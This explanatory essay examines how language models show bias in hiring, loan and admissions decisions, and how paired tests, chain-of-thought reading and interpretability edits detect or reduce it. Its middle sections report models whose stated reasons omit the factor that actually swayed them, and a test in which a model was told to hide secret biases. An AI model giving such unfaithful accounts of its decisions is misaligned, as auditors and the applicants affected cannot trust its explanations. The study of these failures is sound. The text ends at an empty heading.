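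When a model gets a psychologist's question wrong, the error is hard to interpret as evidence of a human bias. The model may reason as people do, or it may have learned how people answer. It may even have read the original experiment. Yechiam and Tarabeih warn that papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies in this way. The finding that 32 cognitive biases in models depend mostly on pretraining doesn't show which explanation is right, since pretraining text could supply either the habits of reasoning or the answers.

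This objection is weaker for the hiring game but still applies, because the psychologists had already published the human results and a model might recognise the game and its groups. However, the models also sorted people strongly in two new settings. The index averaged 1.13 when they resettled refugees from four small ethnic groups, and 1.26 when they assigned conscripts to military camps. Copying the published result seems unlikely to explain this.

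Even so, people and models may have different reasons for relying too much on early results and exploring too little. A human player who tries an unfamiliar group risks losing part of a cash bonus. In the two new settings, the models had no points to earn and were only told to make as many successful placements as possible, but they still kept returning to what had worked.

The same problem arises outside experiments. A judge and a risk-scoring tool may both rate a defendant as likely to reoffend, but Johnson notes that matching ratings don't guarantee similar reasoning. Someone who assumes the tool weighed the case as a judge would could trust its score too much.

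### Who is affected, and how many

Evolutionary theories explain some human biases by how much different mistakes harm the person who makes them. A model's mistakes do it no physical or financial harm. Its developer decides how heavily training penalises each kind of error, and an employer can add a reward such as the diversity bonus. Biased decisions by people and models are alike in that most of the harm falls on the applicant.

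People's stereotypes vary, and most models' stereotypes also varied from one game to the next. How much this variation protects job applicants depends on how employers use the models. Suppose 1,000 managers each decide arbitrarily which of four groups makes the best doctors. About 250 will favour the Tufa, so a Tufa doctor rejected by other managers can apply to them. If all 1,000 employers used one model with a shared memory, it would favour Tufa doctors either everywhere or nowhere.

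Separate copies with separate memories might differ as much as the managers do, but they would still share any fixed habit, like the one that seemed to affect Claude Sonnet 4. Models from different companies can share biases too. Real managers are less independent than the ones in this example, since many learn the same stereotypes from their culture.

Software can apply one bias to far more people than any manager could. Stanford University (2026) describes research on more than 4 million job applications submitted between 2018 and 2022 for nearly 2,000 positions. One company, Pymetrics, assessed all the applicants with simple games that measured traits such as focus and willingness to take risks. Its algorithms then marked each person as recommended or not. A recruiter who spent 96 seconds on each application would need about 53 years of full-time work to get through 4 million.

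### Which is easier to correct?

Researchers can restart a model from the same point, which is a large advantage models have over people. Wu and colleagues ran each version of the hiring game 30 times per model and could change one sentence of the instructions to see the effect. Researchers can't erase a manager's memory and repeat last year's hiring with a different bonus. People may also resist correction because they don't think they need it. The philosopher Thomas Kelly suggests that people judge themselves by their own standards, which they usually find they have met, but judge others by standards those others may not share.

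But a model that is easy to change can still be hard to correct. Training that improves its answers to direct questions may leave its associations in place, and newer models did better on BBQ but sorted people more in the game. A correction can also go too far. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes how researchers changed only the names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts and found small disparities. They cautioned against treating this result as a "fairness fix", because post-training may have overcorrected.

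We cannot yet conclude that machine bias is easier to fix in general. The diversity bonus worked because the researchers knew that all the groups were equal and could count every hire. Employers seldom know whether groups are equal, and a model that retains past decisions may develop a stereotype about a group nobody thought to count, such as applicants from a particular town.

### People who follow a biased model

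Employers often rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes. In one survey, 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review. This safeguard works only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the model.

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants chose between equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. The researchers varied how biased the AI's recommendations were. With neutral recommendations or none, participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. With moderately biased recommendations, they preferred whichever group the AI was biased towards. When the bias was severe, their choices were only slightly less biased than the recommendations.

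People followed the AI whether it favoured white or non-white applicants. An existing prejudice in one direction can't easily explain both results. More likely, participants treated the recommendation as information about who was better, which would be reasonable if the model were sound. The researchers could control the bias because they simulated the recommendations, but participants had less at stake than a manager who has to work with the person hired.

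If an employer later trains a model on these decisions, the bias can pass back into a model. People can pass bias to a model quickly. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and withdrew it 16 hours later because it was praising Hitler and insulting feminists. The University of Washington experiment tested the other direction, from the model to people.

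Whether bias grows over a full loop depends on how much of it each step passes on. Suppose a company's records show a 20-point gap between two groups, and people reproduce 90% of whatever gap a model recommends. If each model exactly copies the gap in its training data, the gap in people's decisions falls to 18 points in the first round and about 16 in the second. If each model instead widens the gap by half, as bias amplification can do, the first model recommends a 30-point gap and people produce a 27-point one. After the second round, the gap in their decisions is about 36 points.

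The reviewers are slightly less biased than the model in both cases, so comparing their decisions with its recommendations wouldn't show whether the gap was growing. An employer could find out by having people decide a random sample of applications without seeing the model's recommendations, then comparing the gap in that sample with the gap in the rest.

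## Can tests and stated reasons reveal a model's biases?

An employer can test a model for bias without knowing how it works. In a paired test, the employer gives the model the same application twice, with one detail changed, such as the applicant's name, and compares the decisions. Some models also write out their reasons for each decision, and those reasons might reveal a bias that nobody thought to test for.

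### Counting the decisions that change

Suppose an employer tests a model on 1,000 applications, each in two versions, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. In 900 pairs, the model makes the same decision on both versions. In the other 100, it accepts only the man 65 times and only the woman 35 times.

The 100 changed decisions don't prove that the name mattered, because a model can respond differently to the same input. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, an investigation of two recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently from one attempt to the next. But if the name had no effect, chance should change about as many decisions in one direction as in the other. The employer therefore needs to check whether a split of 65 to 35 would be unlikely in 100 tosses of a fair coin.

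McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, answers this. If b and c are the numbers of changes in each direction, then

statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here that is 30²/100, or 9. If the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time (p ≈ 0.003). Researchers usually treat a probability below 5% as evidence of a real effect. The estimated bias is (65 − 35)/1,000, or 3 percentage points in favour of men.

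If the employer tests 50 traits, including age, religion and hobbies, a 5% threshold would produce 2.5 false alarms on average even if none of the traits affects the model. The chance of at least one false alarm would be about 92%. To account for this, the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.05/50, or 0.001. The result for names no longer passes at that threshold, although a split of 67 to 33 would have.

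The correction prevents false alarms, but it also makes real biases easier to miss, so a biased model can pass because the test was too small. If the true bias were 2 points, with changed decisions splitting 60 to 40, the employer would need about 2,700 pairs to have an even chance of detecting it at the stricter threshold.

### Why passing a test proves little

A larger test still covers only the traits and situations that someone chose. Fifty traits form 1,225 two-trait combinations, and a model might treat older women differently from both older men and younger women. Testing each of the 50 traits separately in 98 occupations would take 4,900 tests, and at 1,000 pairs per test, the employer would need 4.9 million pairs. The Bonferroni threshold would be about 0.00001, so 100 changed decisions would have to split at least 73 to 27 to meet it.

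The result also depends on how the employer prompts the model. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* gave 22 models pairs of CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and then swapped the names. All 22 models favoured the female names. The same bias may not appear when an employer scores applicants one at a time, and some hiring biases appear only in realistic prompts.

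Opposite biases can also cancel out. Suppose half of the 1,000 applications are for building jobs and half are for nursing jobs, with 50 changed decisions in each half. For the building jobs, 35 changes favour the man and 15 the woman. For the nursing jobs, the numbers are reversed. Over the whole test, the split is 50 to 50 and McNemar's statistic is zero, but within each occupation the statistic is 8 (p ≈ 0.005) and the gap is 4 points.

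### A study in which the biases cancelled out

*Automating inequality?*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in November 2026, found this pattern in six language models. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, lists them as Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek 3.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4. The researchers had the models write 35,280 résumés for 98 US occupations, an average of 60 per model for each occupation. They varied only the applicant's sex, then asked the models to score the applicants and suggest salaries.

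Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports that women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%. The average gap across all occupations was close to zero.

An overall average like this depends on which occupations the tester includes. If a test drew 80% of its applications from the male-dominated occupations and 20% from the female-dominated ones, the same models would show a gap of 1.6% against women. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School suggests that such cancelling explains why earlier studies contradicted one another. It may also explain why this study's own findings changed. An earlier version, *Generative AI and Labor Market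 Discrimination* (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024), reported that models discriminated against women, especially in male-dominated occupations. But language models have also changed since 2024, so the mix of occupations may not be the reason.

Even a 2.7% difference in scores can matter when an employer uses a cut-off. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, the cut-off is 80, and 2.2% of applicants fall on each point near it. Lowering the women's scores by 2.7%, or about 2.2 points, would push nearly 5% of them below the cut-off. In the researchers' simulation of hiring, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening.

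The bias came from both writing and scoring. The models more often described women as friendly, helpful and willing to take on extra duties, which seldom lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to sex, a classifier could still tell from the wording, with 81% accuracy, whether a model had written the résumé for a man or a woman. The models also scored the same document differently when the researchers changed only the stated sex. A paired test that swaps the name on a finished résumé measures the bias in scoring but misses any harm already done by the wording.

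The way a test indicates sex can change the result. When the researchers stated the person's sex directly, the models suggested salaries 1.6% lower for women on average, or about $79 a month less on a salary of $5,000. When they used men's and women's names instead, five of the six models still suggested less for women in occupations with a large pay gap, but GPT 5.4 suggested more.

Asking the models to be neutral made little difference. Carrasco Farré reports that telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, far more than the original gap. Detailed information about education and experience made the wording of the résumés less stereotyped but did not remove the bias in scoring.

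All these results come from experiments in English based on the US labour market, so they can't show how many real applicants lost a job. But averages can also hide bias in real hiring data. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined each position separately, using the 4 million applications that Pymetrics had assessed. They found that 25.9% of applications from Black candidates and 14.7% of those from Asian candidates went to positions where the algorithm had an adverse impact on their group, by the standards of US employment law. Earlier research that pooled the company's data had found very little adverse impact.

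The applicants differed in more than their race, so this was not a paired test, and the gaps alone can't show what caused them. Anyone who checks nearly 2,000 positions separately should also expect some to fail by chance.

### When a model leaves out the real reason

A model's chain of thought might reveal a bias that testers hadn't thought to check for. If a model writes that it refused a loan because of the applicant's religion, testers can discover that bias without having suspected it. But this works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it cites the factors that actually affected the decision.

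Early evidence suggested that stated reasons are an unreliable guide to a model's biases. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added cues that pushed language models towards a particular answer, for example by ordering the options in a set of worked examples so that the right one always came first. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) recounts that the models' reasoning often failed to reflect what had caused the answer, though it could still read like a coherent argument for it.

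Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automatic search for such omissions in decisions about people. They define an unverbalised bias by two conditions. First, adding or removing a factor must change the model's decisions more often in one direction than in the other, by a statistically significant margin on McNemar's test. Second, the model must seldom cite the factor when its decision changes:

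(changed pairs where the reasoning cites the factor) / (all changed pairs) ≤ 0.3

A model's reasoning cites a factor if it uses the factor to justify the decision, even in a paraphrase, or dismisses the factor as irrelevant. Repeating a detail from the application does not count.

The search needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so outsiders can run it on a commercial product. The program first sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications, without seeing any decisions, and suggests factors that might affect the decisions. It also writes instructions for adding each factor to an application and for removing it. Another model then discards a factor if the versions with and without it differ in some unintended way. This check removed 42% of the candidates.

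Next, the program gives the original applications to the model under test and drops any factor that the model cites in its reasoning more than 30% of the time. It tests the remaining factors on pairs, starting with 200 applications and doubling the number at each stage. After each stage, it drops factors that the model cites too often in changed pairs, then applies McNemar's test to the rest with a Bonferroni threshold.

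Checking the results after every stage raises the risk of a false positive, so the program requires much stronger evidence early on. If the final p-value threshold is 0.001, a factor tested on half of the applications needs a p-value of about 0.000003 or lower to be accepted at that point. The program also stops testing a factor if its chance of reaching significance falls below 1%. Together, these rules reduce the computation by about a third.

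### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues had seven models decide whether to interview job applicants (1,336 cases), approve loans (2,500) and admit students to university (1,500). The loan and university applications were synthetic. The models were Gemma 3 in two sizes, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4.

| Task | What the model favoured | Models affected | Size in percentage points |
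|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Black-sounding names or similar cues | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Ability in Spanish | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religions | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Good English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | Formal writing | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Admissions | Women | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Racial minorities | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

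Researchers had already found the hiring biases about sex and race by hand. The preferences for Spanish, good English and formal writing were new findings, and an auditor checking a standard list of protected attributes would probably have missed them. The job description didn't mention any language.

Every effect related to sex favoured women, whereas *Automating inequality?* found lower scores for women. These results may not conflict, because the hiring task used only one job description, for a software engineer, and women make up more than a tenth of software engineers. The two studies also used different models and résumés. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest repeating the test with jobs such as nurse and chief executive, which would show whether the direction of the effect depends on the occupation.

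A model's stated reasons may not reveal its bias, as a test of Claude Sonnet 4 on loan applications shows. A program added a sentence about the applicant's religion and left the finances unchanged. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from the majority religion. In one pair, it refused one version, giving the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive reason, but approved the other, writing that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Across all the pairs where the decision changed, the model cited religion in only 12.4%.

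### Decisions that changed by chance

The model left out less than that 12.4% suggests, because religion didn't cause every change. The published effect and p-value imply that about 355 of the 2,500 pairs had different decisions, with about 224 favouring the minority religion and 131 going the other way. If chance produced those 131 and an equal number in the opposite direction, religion changed only about 93 decisions, and the model had no influence of religion to report in the other 262.

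The model cited religion in about 44 of the changed pairs. Even if all 44 were among the 93 decisions that religion changed, the model would still not have cited religion in more than half of them. So I think the conclusion holds for this case, though by a smaller margin than the percentage suggests.

For the same reason, the 30% limit is quite loose. In the employer's test of names, chance could readily explain all but the excess of 30 changes in favour of men. If the model had cited the name in all 30 of those pairs and in none of the other 70, its citation rate would be exactly 30%, and the search would still classify this as an unverbalised bias. Arcuschin and colleagues found that citation rates fell into two clusters, one low and one high, so moving the limit made little difference to their results. Running each application twice without changing anything would still help show how often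 decisions change by chance alone.

Arcuschin and colleagues also describe their effect sizes as lower bounds, because their strict thresholds suppress borderline findings. This is a good reason to think they missed some biases, but not that they underestimated the ones they found, because reporting only results that pass a strict threshold tends to select those that chance has inflated. About a third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, perhaps because the intervals ignore the pairing, so the exact sizes deserve some caution.

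### What the search can miss

The researchers checked the method by instructing Gemma 3 27B to be biased, sometimes secretly and sometimes openly. The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly set aside all 40 open ones. But a bias that comes from an explicit instruction may be easier to find than one a model picked up in training. In five repeated runs on loans with one model, the search found a bias about sex every time and one about good English four times. No two runs found biases in opposite directions.

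Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions and leave it to others to judge whether the shift is wrong for the task, so a bias found by this search is not necessarily unfair. For example, a university might reasonably care about formal writing, but a bank would find doing so harder to justify.

The list of factors is incomplete too, because the search tests only those that a language model proposes. The search also can't always isolate a factor. The program sometimes created unlikely applicants, such as a Hindu called Miguel Garcia, and a model might react to the odd combination. The search can also miss a reason that is stated indirectly, as when the reasoning cites a hobby that is more common in one group instead of naming the group.

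A model with fewer unverbalised biases is not necessarily fairer. GPT-4.1 cited one race-related factor in 6% of its ordinary answers, while Grok 4.1 Fast cited it in 67.5%. When judging admissions, Grok sometimes gave diversity as a reason to accept someone. The search found no unverbalised biases there, but Grok could still be biased in ways it states openly.

In loan decisions, Grok's written reasoning mentioned applicants' backgrounds but described them as irrelevant. The search counts such a dismissal as a citation, so it could drop a factor even if it still affected the decisions. The same disclaimer could reassure an auditor who read only the reasoning.

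### Do newer reasoning models admit more?

Balasubramanian and colleagues treat such a dismissal as unfaithful. They tested models that handle both images and text on 100 questions about which of two objects in a picture was closer to the camera. Each question had two versions, one with a cue pointing to the right answer and one with a cue pointing to the wrong one. Some cues were obvious, such as a written hint or an asterisk beside an option. Others were subtle, such as the order of the options or a thicker box around one object.

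When a cue changed the answer, GPT-4.1 classified the model's reasoning as relying on the cue, mentioning but discarding it, or never mentioning it. Only reasoning that relied on the cue counted as faithful.

Models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning cited the cues much more often than other models, and the cues affected their accuracy less. The other models, including those taught to reason by fine-tuning on examples, almost never cited a cue, even when it had a large effect. The difference may come from rewarding correct answers, as James Chua and Owain Evans suggested after finding a similar pattern in 2025.

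The improvement was much weaker for subtle cues. Explanations from models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned visual cues less often than written ones, and those from text-only reasoning models seldom mentioned the order of the options. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that explicit hints appear in explanations because following them looks reasonable. If so, an applicant's name or religion is probably among the influences least likely to appear, because neither is easy to present as a good reason for refusing a loan.

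A direct comparison on loan decisions found no improvement in how openly models state their biases. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related model that learned from example answers. Their search set aside 97.0% of the factors for QwQ-32B and 97.2% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct because they appeared in the model's reasoning, and it found the same number of unverbalised biases in each. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but it tests decisions about people, while most of the evidence for greater openness comes from tests with hints and puzzles.

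Unfaithful reasoning can still show signs of bias. Balasubramanian and colleagues found many cases in which a model reasoned correctly towards one answer and then abruptly gave another. An auditor could look for these reversals without knowing which cue caused them, but would miss cases where the model argued coherently for the wrong answer.

### Can reasoning look fair when the answer is not?

Bias in a model's reasoning can be measured separately from bias in its answer. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the two in five open models, using questions from BBQ. A typical question describes two people from different groups who went to a restaurant that then blew up, and asks who was responsible. If the question gives no further information, the right answer is that nobody can tell.

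The correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was below 0.6 in most cases. At 0.6, one measure would account for 36% of the variation in the other, so an auditor could still learn something from the reasoning, but many answers would be more or less biased than the reasoning suggested.

Some of the mismatch may come from the measurements. The researchers used another language model, with 70 billion parameters, to label pieces of reasoning as biased or unbiased, and they treated its labels as the standard. Errors in those labels would usually make the correlation look weaker than it is. The researchers' own method has a different problem. It classifies reasoning as biased if the reasoning supports a biased answer or conflicts with an unbiased one, so part of the relationship they wanted to measure is built into the method.

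Rajwal and colleagues conclude that models, "unlike human beings", can make biased decisions without biased thoughts. But their experiment didn't test people, and the contrast is doubtful because people who sincerely reject a stereotype can still show that bias on indirect tests.

The reasoning still has some influence on a model's answers. When the researchers put unbiased reasoning into the prompt, all five models gave less biased answers, and biased reasoning had the opposite effect. But asking the models to reason step by step made some of them more biased and others less, so an employer would need to run the paired test both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

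## Can looking inside a model show and remove its biases?

Anyone who has a model's weights can calculate how much each input contributed to a decision, look for race or sex in the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing an input), and change those numbers to see whether the decision changes. In one hiring experiment, such a change reduced a racial gap of nearly 12 percentage points to less than one. Other attempts have had mixed results, and none of these methods gives a readable account of how a large model decides.

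### Dividing the blame between inputs

Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to a decision. The best-known method is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It uses a rule from game theory to reveal the inputs one at a time, record how much each one changes the prediction, and average each input's effect over every possible order.

Suppose a bank calculates risk from two inputs. Input a is 1 if the applicant lives in the north of the city and 0 if in the south. Input b is 1 for members of group A and 0 for everyone else. The city is completely segregated, so a and b are equal for every applicant, and half of the applicants live on each side. The bank could use any of three formulas:

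| Formula | Score for a northern applicant | Average score | Blame on postcode | Blame on race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a + b | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2b | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The formulas give every applicant the same score, so the bank would refuse the same people whichever one it used. But an auditor who relied on the attributions would clear the bank of using race in the first case and accuse it in the last.

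Another version of SHAP estimates a hidden input from the ones already revealed. Because race and postcode can each be inferred from the other in this city, this version attributes the score equally to both for all three formulas, even when the formula ignores race. Both versions are correct, but the first measures what the formula uses, while this one measures what we can learn about the score from each input.

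All three formulas fit the bank's records equally well, so the records don't determine which one training will produce. A common technique penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 for a + b and 4 for each of the others, so training with it would produce a + b. Whether the formula gives race any weight may therefore depend on a technical setting that nobody chose with fairness in mind.

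Real cities are less segregated, and the formulas would give different results for members of group A who live in the south. An auditor could test the model on those people, but a more segregated city has fewer of them. Group A fares just as badly whichever of the three formulas the model uses, and the attribution can't show whether that is fair.

### Finding race in the activations

SHAP approximates a model from outside, as Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) point out in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*. Probing uses the model's internal activations instead. A researcher runs the model on texts about two groups, records the activations, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from them which group each text is about. If the probe also succeeds on new texts, the activations contain information about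 the group. The classifier that recognised dialect at least 99% of the time was a probe.

A probe can't show whether the model uses the information. For example, a layer might have only two activations, one that rises with an applicant's experience and another that is about 3 for men and 1 for women. A probe would identify every applicant's sex from the second activation. But if the rest of the model accepts everyone whose first activation is above 4, sex has no effect on the decision.

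Activation patching tests whether a model uses what a probe can read. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the original application and record its score for "yes".
2. Change the applicant's race, run the model again and save the activations.
3. Run the original application once more, but replace the activations of one component, such as a layer, with the saved ones.

The component's effect is the score in the third run minus the score in the first. Suppose the model scores an application at 1.2 with a white-sounding name and 1.5 with a Black-sounding one. If replacing layer 10's activations raises the first score to 1.4, then 0.2 of the 0.3 difference can pass through that layer. In the two-number example, replacing the second number would change nothing. Yahia and colleagues used a version of this method when they copied activations between base and post-trained models.

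Often no single component accounts for much of a model's bias. Anderson and colleagues studied TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data, on the COMPAS records and on a medical dataset about urinary infections in small children. Switching off any one of its 12 layers reduced the effect of race on the predictions by at most 1.6%. The influence of race may be spread over many layers, or the remaining layers may make up for the one switched off.

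A neuron's activity is also a poor guide to its influence on a model's answers. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) asked three language models to guess patients' race from clinical notes that mentioned only a language or a country. Llama-3.1-8B classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Its neurons for indirect cues such as "Vietnamese" were more active than those for explicit terms such as "Asian", but changing the neurons for explicit terms altered its answers more. Hu and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network partly compensate for changes to the neurons for indirect cues.

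Gender may be easier to locate than other traits. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) reports that researchers have found distinct "gender neurons", while other social and cultural biases are often spread more widely through a model. Even so, *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) found that switching off the neurons most associated with stereotypes in GPT-2, a small, old model, barely changed how likely it was to produce stereotypes.

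### Removing a direction

If a model represents a trait as a direction among its activations, a developer can try to erase that direction. In the two-number layer, suppose the average activations are (4, 3) for men and (4, 1) for women. The difference is (0, 2), so the direction of sex is u = (0, 1). The averages lie at 3 and 1 along this direction, with a midpoint m of 2. The edit moves every applicant to the midpoint:

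v′ = v − (v·u − m) × u

Here v is the applicant's original pair of activations, and v·u is how far v lies along the direction u. A man at (5, 3.2) and a woman at (5, 0.9), who have the same experience, both move to (5, 2). These two activations are now the same for both applicants, so the rest of the model can't use them to distinguish the man from the woman.

A cruder edit sets the second number to zero. No applicant in the example had a zero there, so the rest of the model would receive a value it was never trained to handle.

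The method depends on the examples used to find the direction. Suppose the men in them also happened to have more experience, with average activations of (5, 3) for men and (3, 1) for women. The difference is now (2, 2), which mixes experience with sex. If the developer removes that direction, two men whose experience differed by 2 will differ by only 1 on the first number, so the model loses some of the information the employer needs. The edit also leaves some of the bias, because a man and a woman with equal experience will still have different activations.

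It can also miss traces that don't lie along a single direction. If one group's activations are split evenly between −2 and 2 and the other's are all at 0, both groups average 0. Comparing averages would then find no difference, but a more flexible classifier could separate the groups perfectly. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) recounts that in 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg found stereotyped words still clustered together after researchers had removed the gender direction from word embeddings.

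### A hiring test that looked clean

The strongest evidence for internal edits comes from *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). Earlier studies had found that telling a language model not to discriminate removed most racial and gender bias from its hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks tested whether this held in more realistic conditions.

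The researchers took 111 real résumés from IT workers and changed the names and pronouns to suggest Black or white men or women. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias: a short legal reminder, an emphatic warning against discrimination in either direction, advice to check for hidden assumptions, or a long statement about neutrality. With simple prompts, the models showed little bias.

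The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as Meta's name, its office locations and text about company culture from its careers page. The models began to favour Black applicants over white ones. The gap, averaged over the four instructions, was 6 to 9 percentage points for Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, and nearly 12 for Mistral Small 24B. The models also began to favour women over men, though usually by less. The bias remained when the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text, so those passages can't be the main cause.

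Other researchers have found bias in the same direction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications and found that newer models tended to favour Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points.

No instruction worked best for every model. With the emphatic warning, Mistral's gap was 4 points, compared with 13 to 15 with the other instructions. But Gemini's gap with the same warning was nearly 11 points, twice as large as with the advice about hidden assumptions. With the legal reminder, the gap was 1 point for GPT-4o and 11 points for Claude. An employer who chose an instruction by testing it on one model could therefore get a larger gap with another.

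*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking two models to ignore race and gender mostly reduced their bias, but made their answers less like the ones they gave when they didn't have that information. In some cases, a model that had favoured a group became biased against it.

In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, the racial gap shrank to between 0 and 4 points when the commercial models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The gap rose again to between 5 and 8 points when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

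In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet gave different decisions on 63 résumés depending on the applicant's apparent race or sex, and none of its explanations mentioned either. It accepted "Tamika Williams" because skills from a military career were transferable, while rejecting "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because of that military background. Chance may explain some of the 63 differences, but the overall gap of 10 to 11 points is too large for chance to explain them all.

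### What the edit changed

Karvonen and Marks then edited four models whose weights are public. They averaged each group's activations over a separate set of artificial texts about job applicants, borrowers and others, and used the differences between these averages to find the directions for race and sex. They scaled each difference by how much the activations normally vary. At every layer and token, they then moved the activations along these directions to the midpoint between the groups. The table shows the results for race, averaged over the four instructions. Positive gaps favour Black applicants, and the last column gives the change in score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

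| Model | Gap with simple prompt | Gap with Meta's details | Gap after the edit | MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The remaining gaps are tiny. Each instruction had about 222 applications from each racial group, so changing a single decision moves the gap by nearly half a percentage point.

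The edit also reduced bias when the researchers replaced the names with an alumni group from a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. Mistral favoured the Black universities by 7.6 points before the edit and the white ones by about 1 point after it. The direction had come from texts that named or described people, not from alumni groups, so it seems to capture something more general than a list of names.

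The paper says that bias after the edit was always below 2.5%, but this is true only of the averages across four instructions, and an employer will use just one. With the advice about hidden assumptions, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 3.6 points before the edit and 5.4 points after it.

The edit also changed how many people got an interview. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B accepted 53.5% of applicants before the edit and 67.0% after it. This rise is too large to be mainly the correction of bias, which is how Karvonen and Marks explain such changes. Before the edit, the model accepted about 48% of white and 59% of Black applicants, so treating everyone as well as the favoured group would have raised the overall rate to only 59%. The model became more lenient as well as fairer between races, which matters if the employer has only 20 interviews to offer.

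The Gemma-3 models also stopped giving usable answers when the researchers set the race and sex directions to zero, as in the cruder edit above.

### Bias that doesn't reach the answers

A model can look fair in a simple test but discriminate in a realistic one, so examining its internals might reveal bias earlier. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (August 2026), Fuentes and Mueller tried to measure how competent a model takes a person to be, separately from how it treats them.

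The researchers found a direction for competence by comparing activations on sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with those on sentences from beginners. They then gave three small models 2,000 questions about 20 occupations, each followed by a remark about the user, such as "For reference, I'm a woman, and I'm a developer." The internal score was how far the activations lay along that direction. The external measure was the reading level of the answer, assuming that a model writes more complex text for someone it represents as an expert.

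Pushing activations along the direction made the answers harder to read, and pushing them the other way made the answers simpler. In a hiring task, the same pushes moved the share of applicants that Gemma-2-2B accepted from 50% up to 75% or down to 25%.

Fuentes and Mueller report that irrelevant traits changed the internal score. Gemma-2-2B, for example, scored white and Black users higher than Hispanic and Asian users. But the reading level of the answers hardly varied with race or sex, though it did vary with income, and the models accepted applicants of each race and sex at similar rates. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of a model's behaviour can underestimate its bias.

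The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. A caption in the same paper reports no significant differences between races or sexes, which seems to contradict the text. The pushes show that a large change along the direction affects decisions, but not that the much smaller differences between groups do. In Llama-3-8B, rejected applicants often had higher competence scores than accepted ones, so the direction was a poor guide to that model's selection criteria. The study proposes no way to remove the differences it found.

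Still, a hidden difference could start to matter when the prompt changes. Karvonen and Marks tested whether such differences could serve as a warning sign in their own models. Models with more internal features related to race or sex seemed to become more biased once the company details were added. But the researchers don't treat this result as established. They had few models, made many choices in the analysis, and couldn't consistently predict which instructions would fail.

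### Edits that fail or do harm

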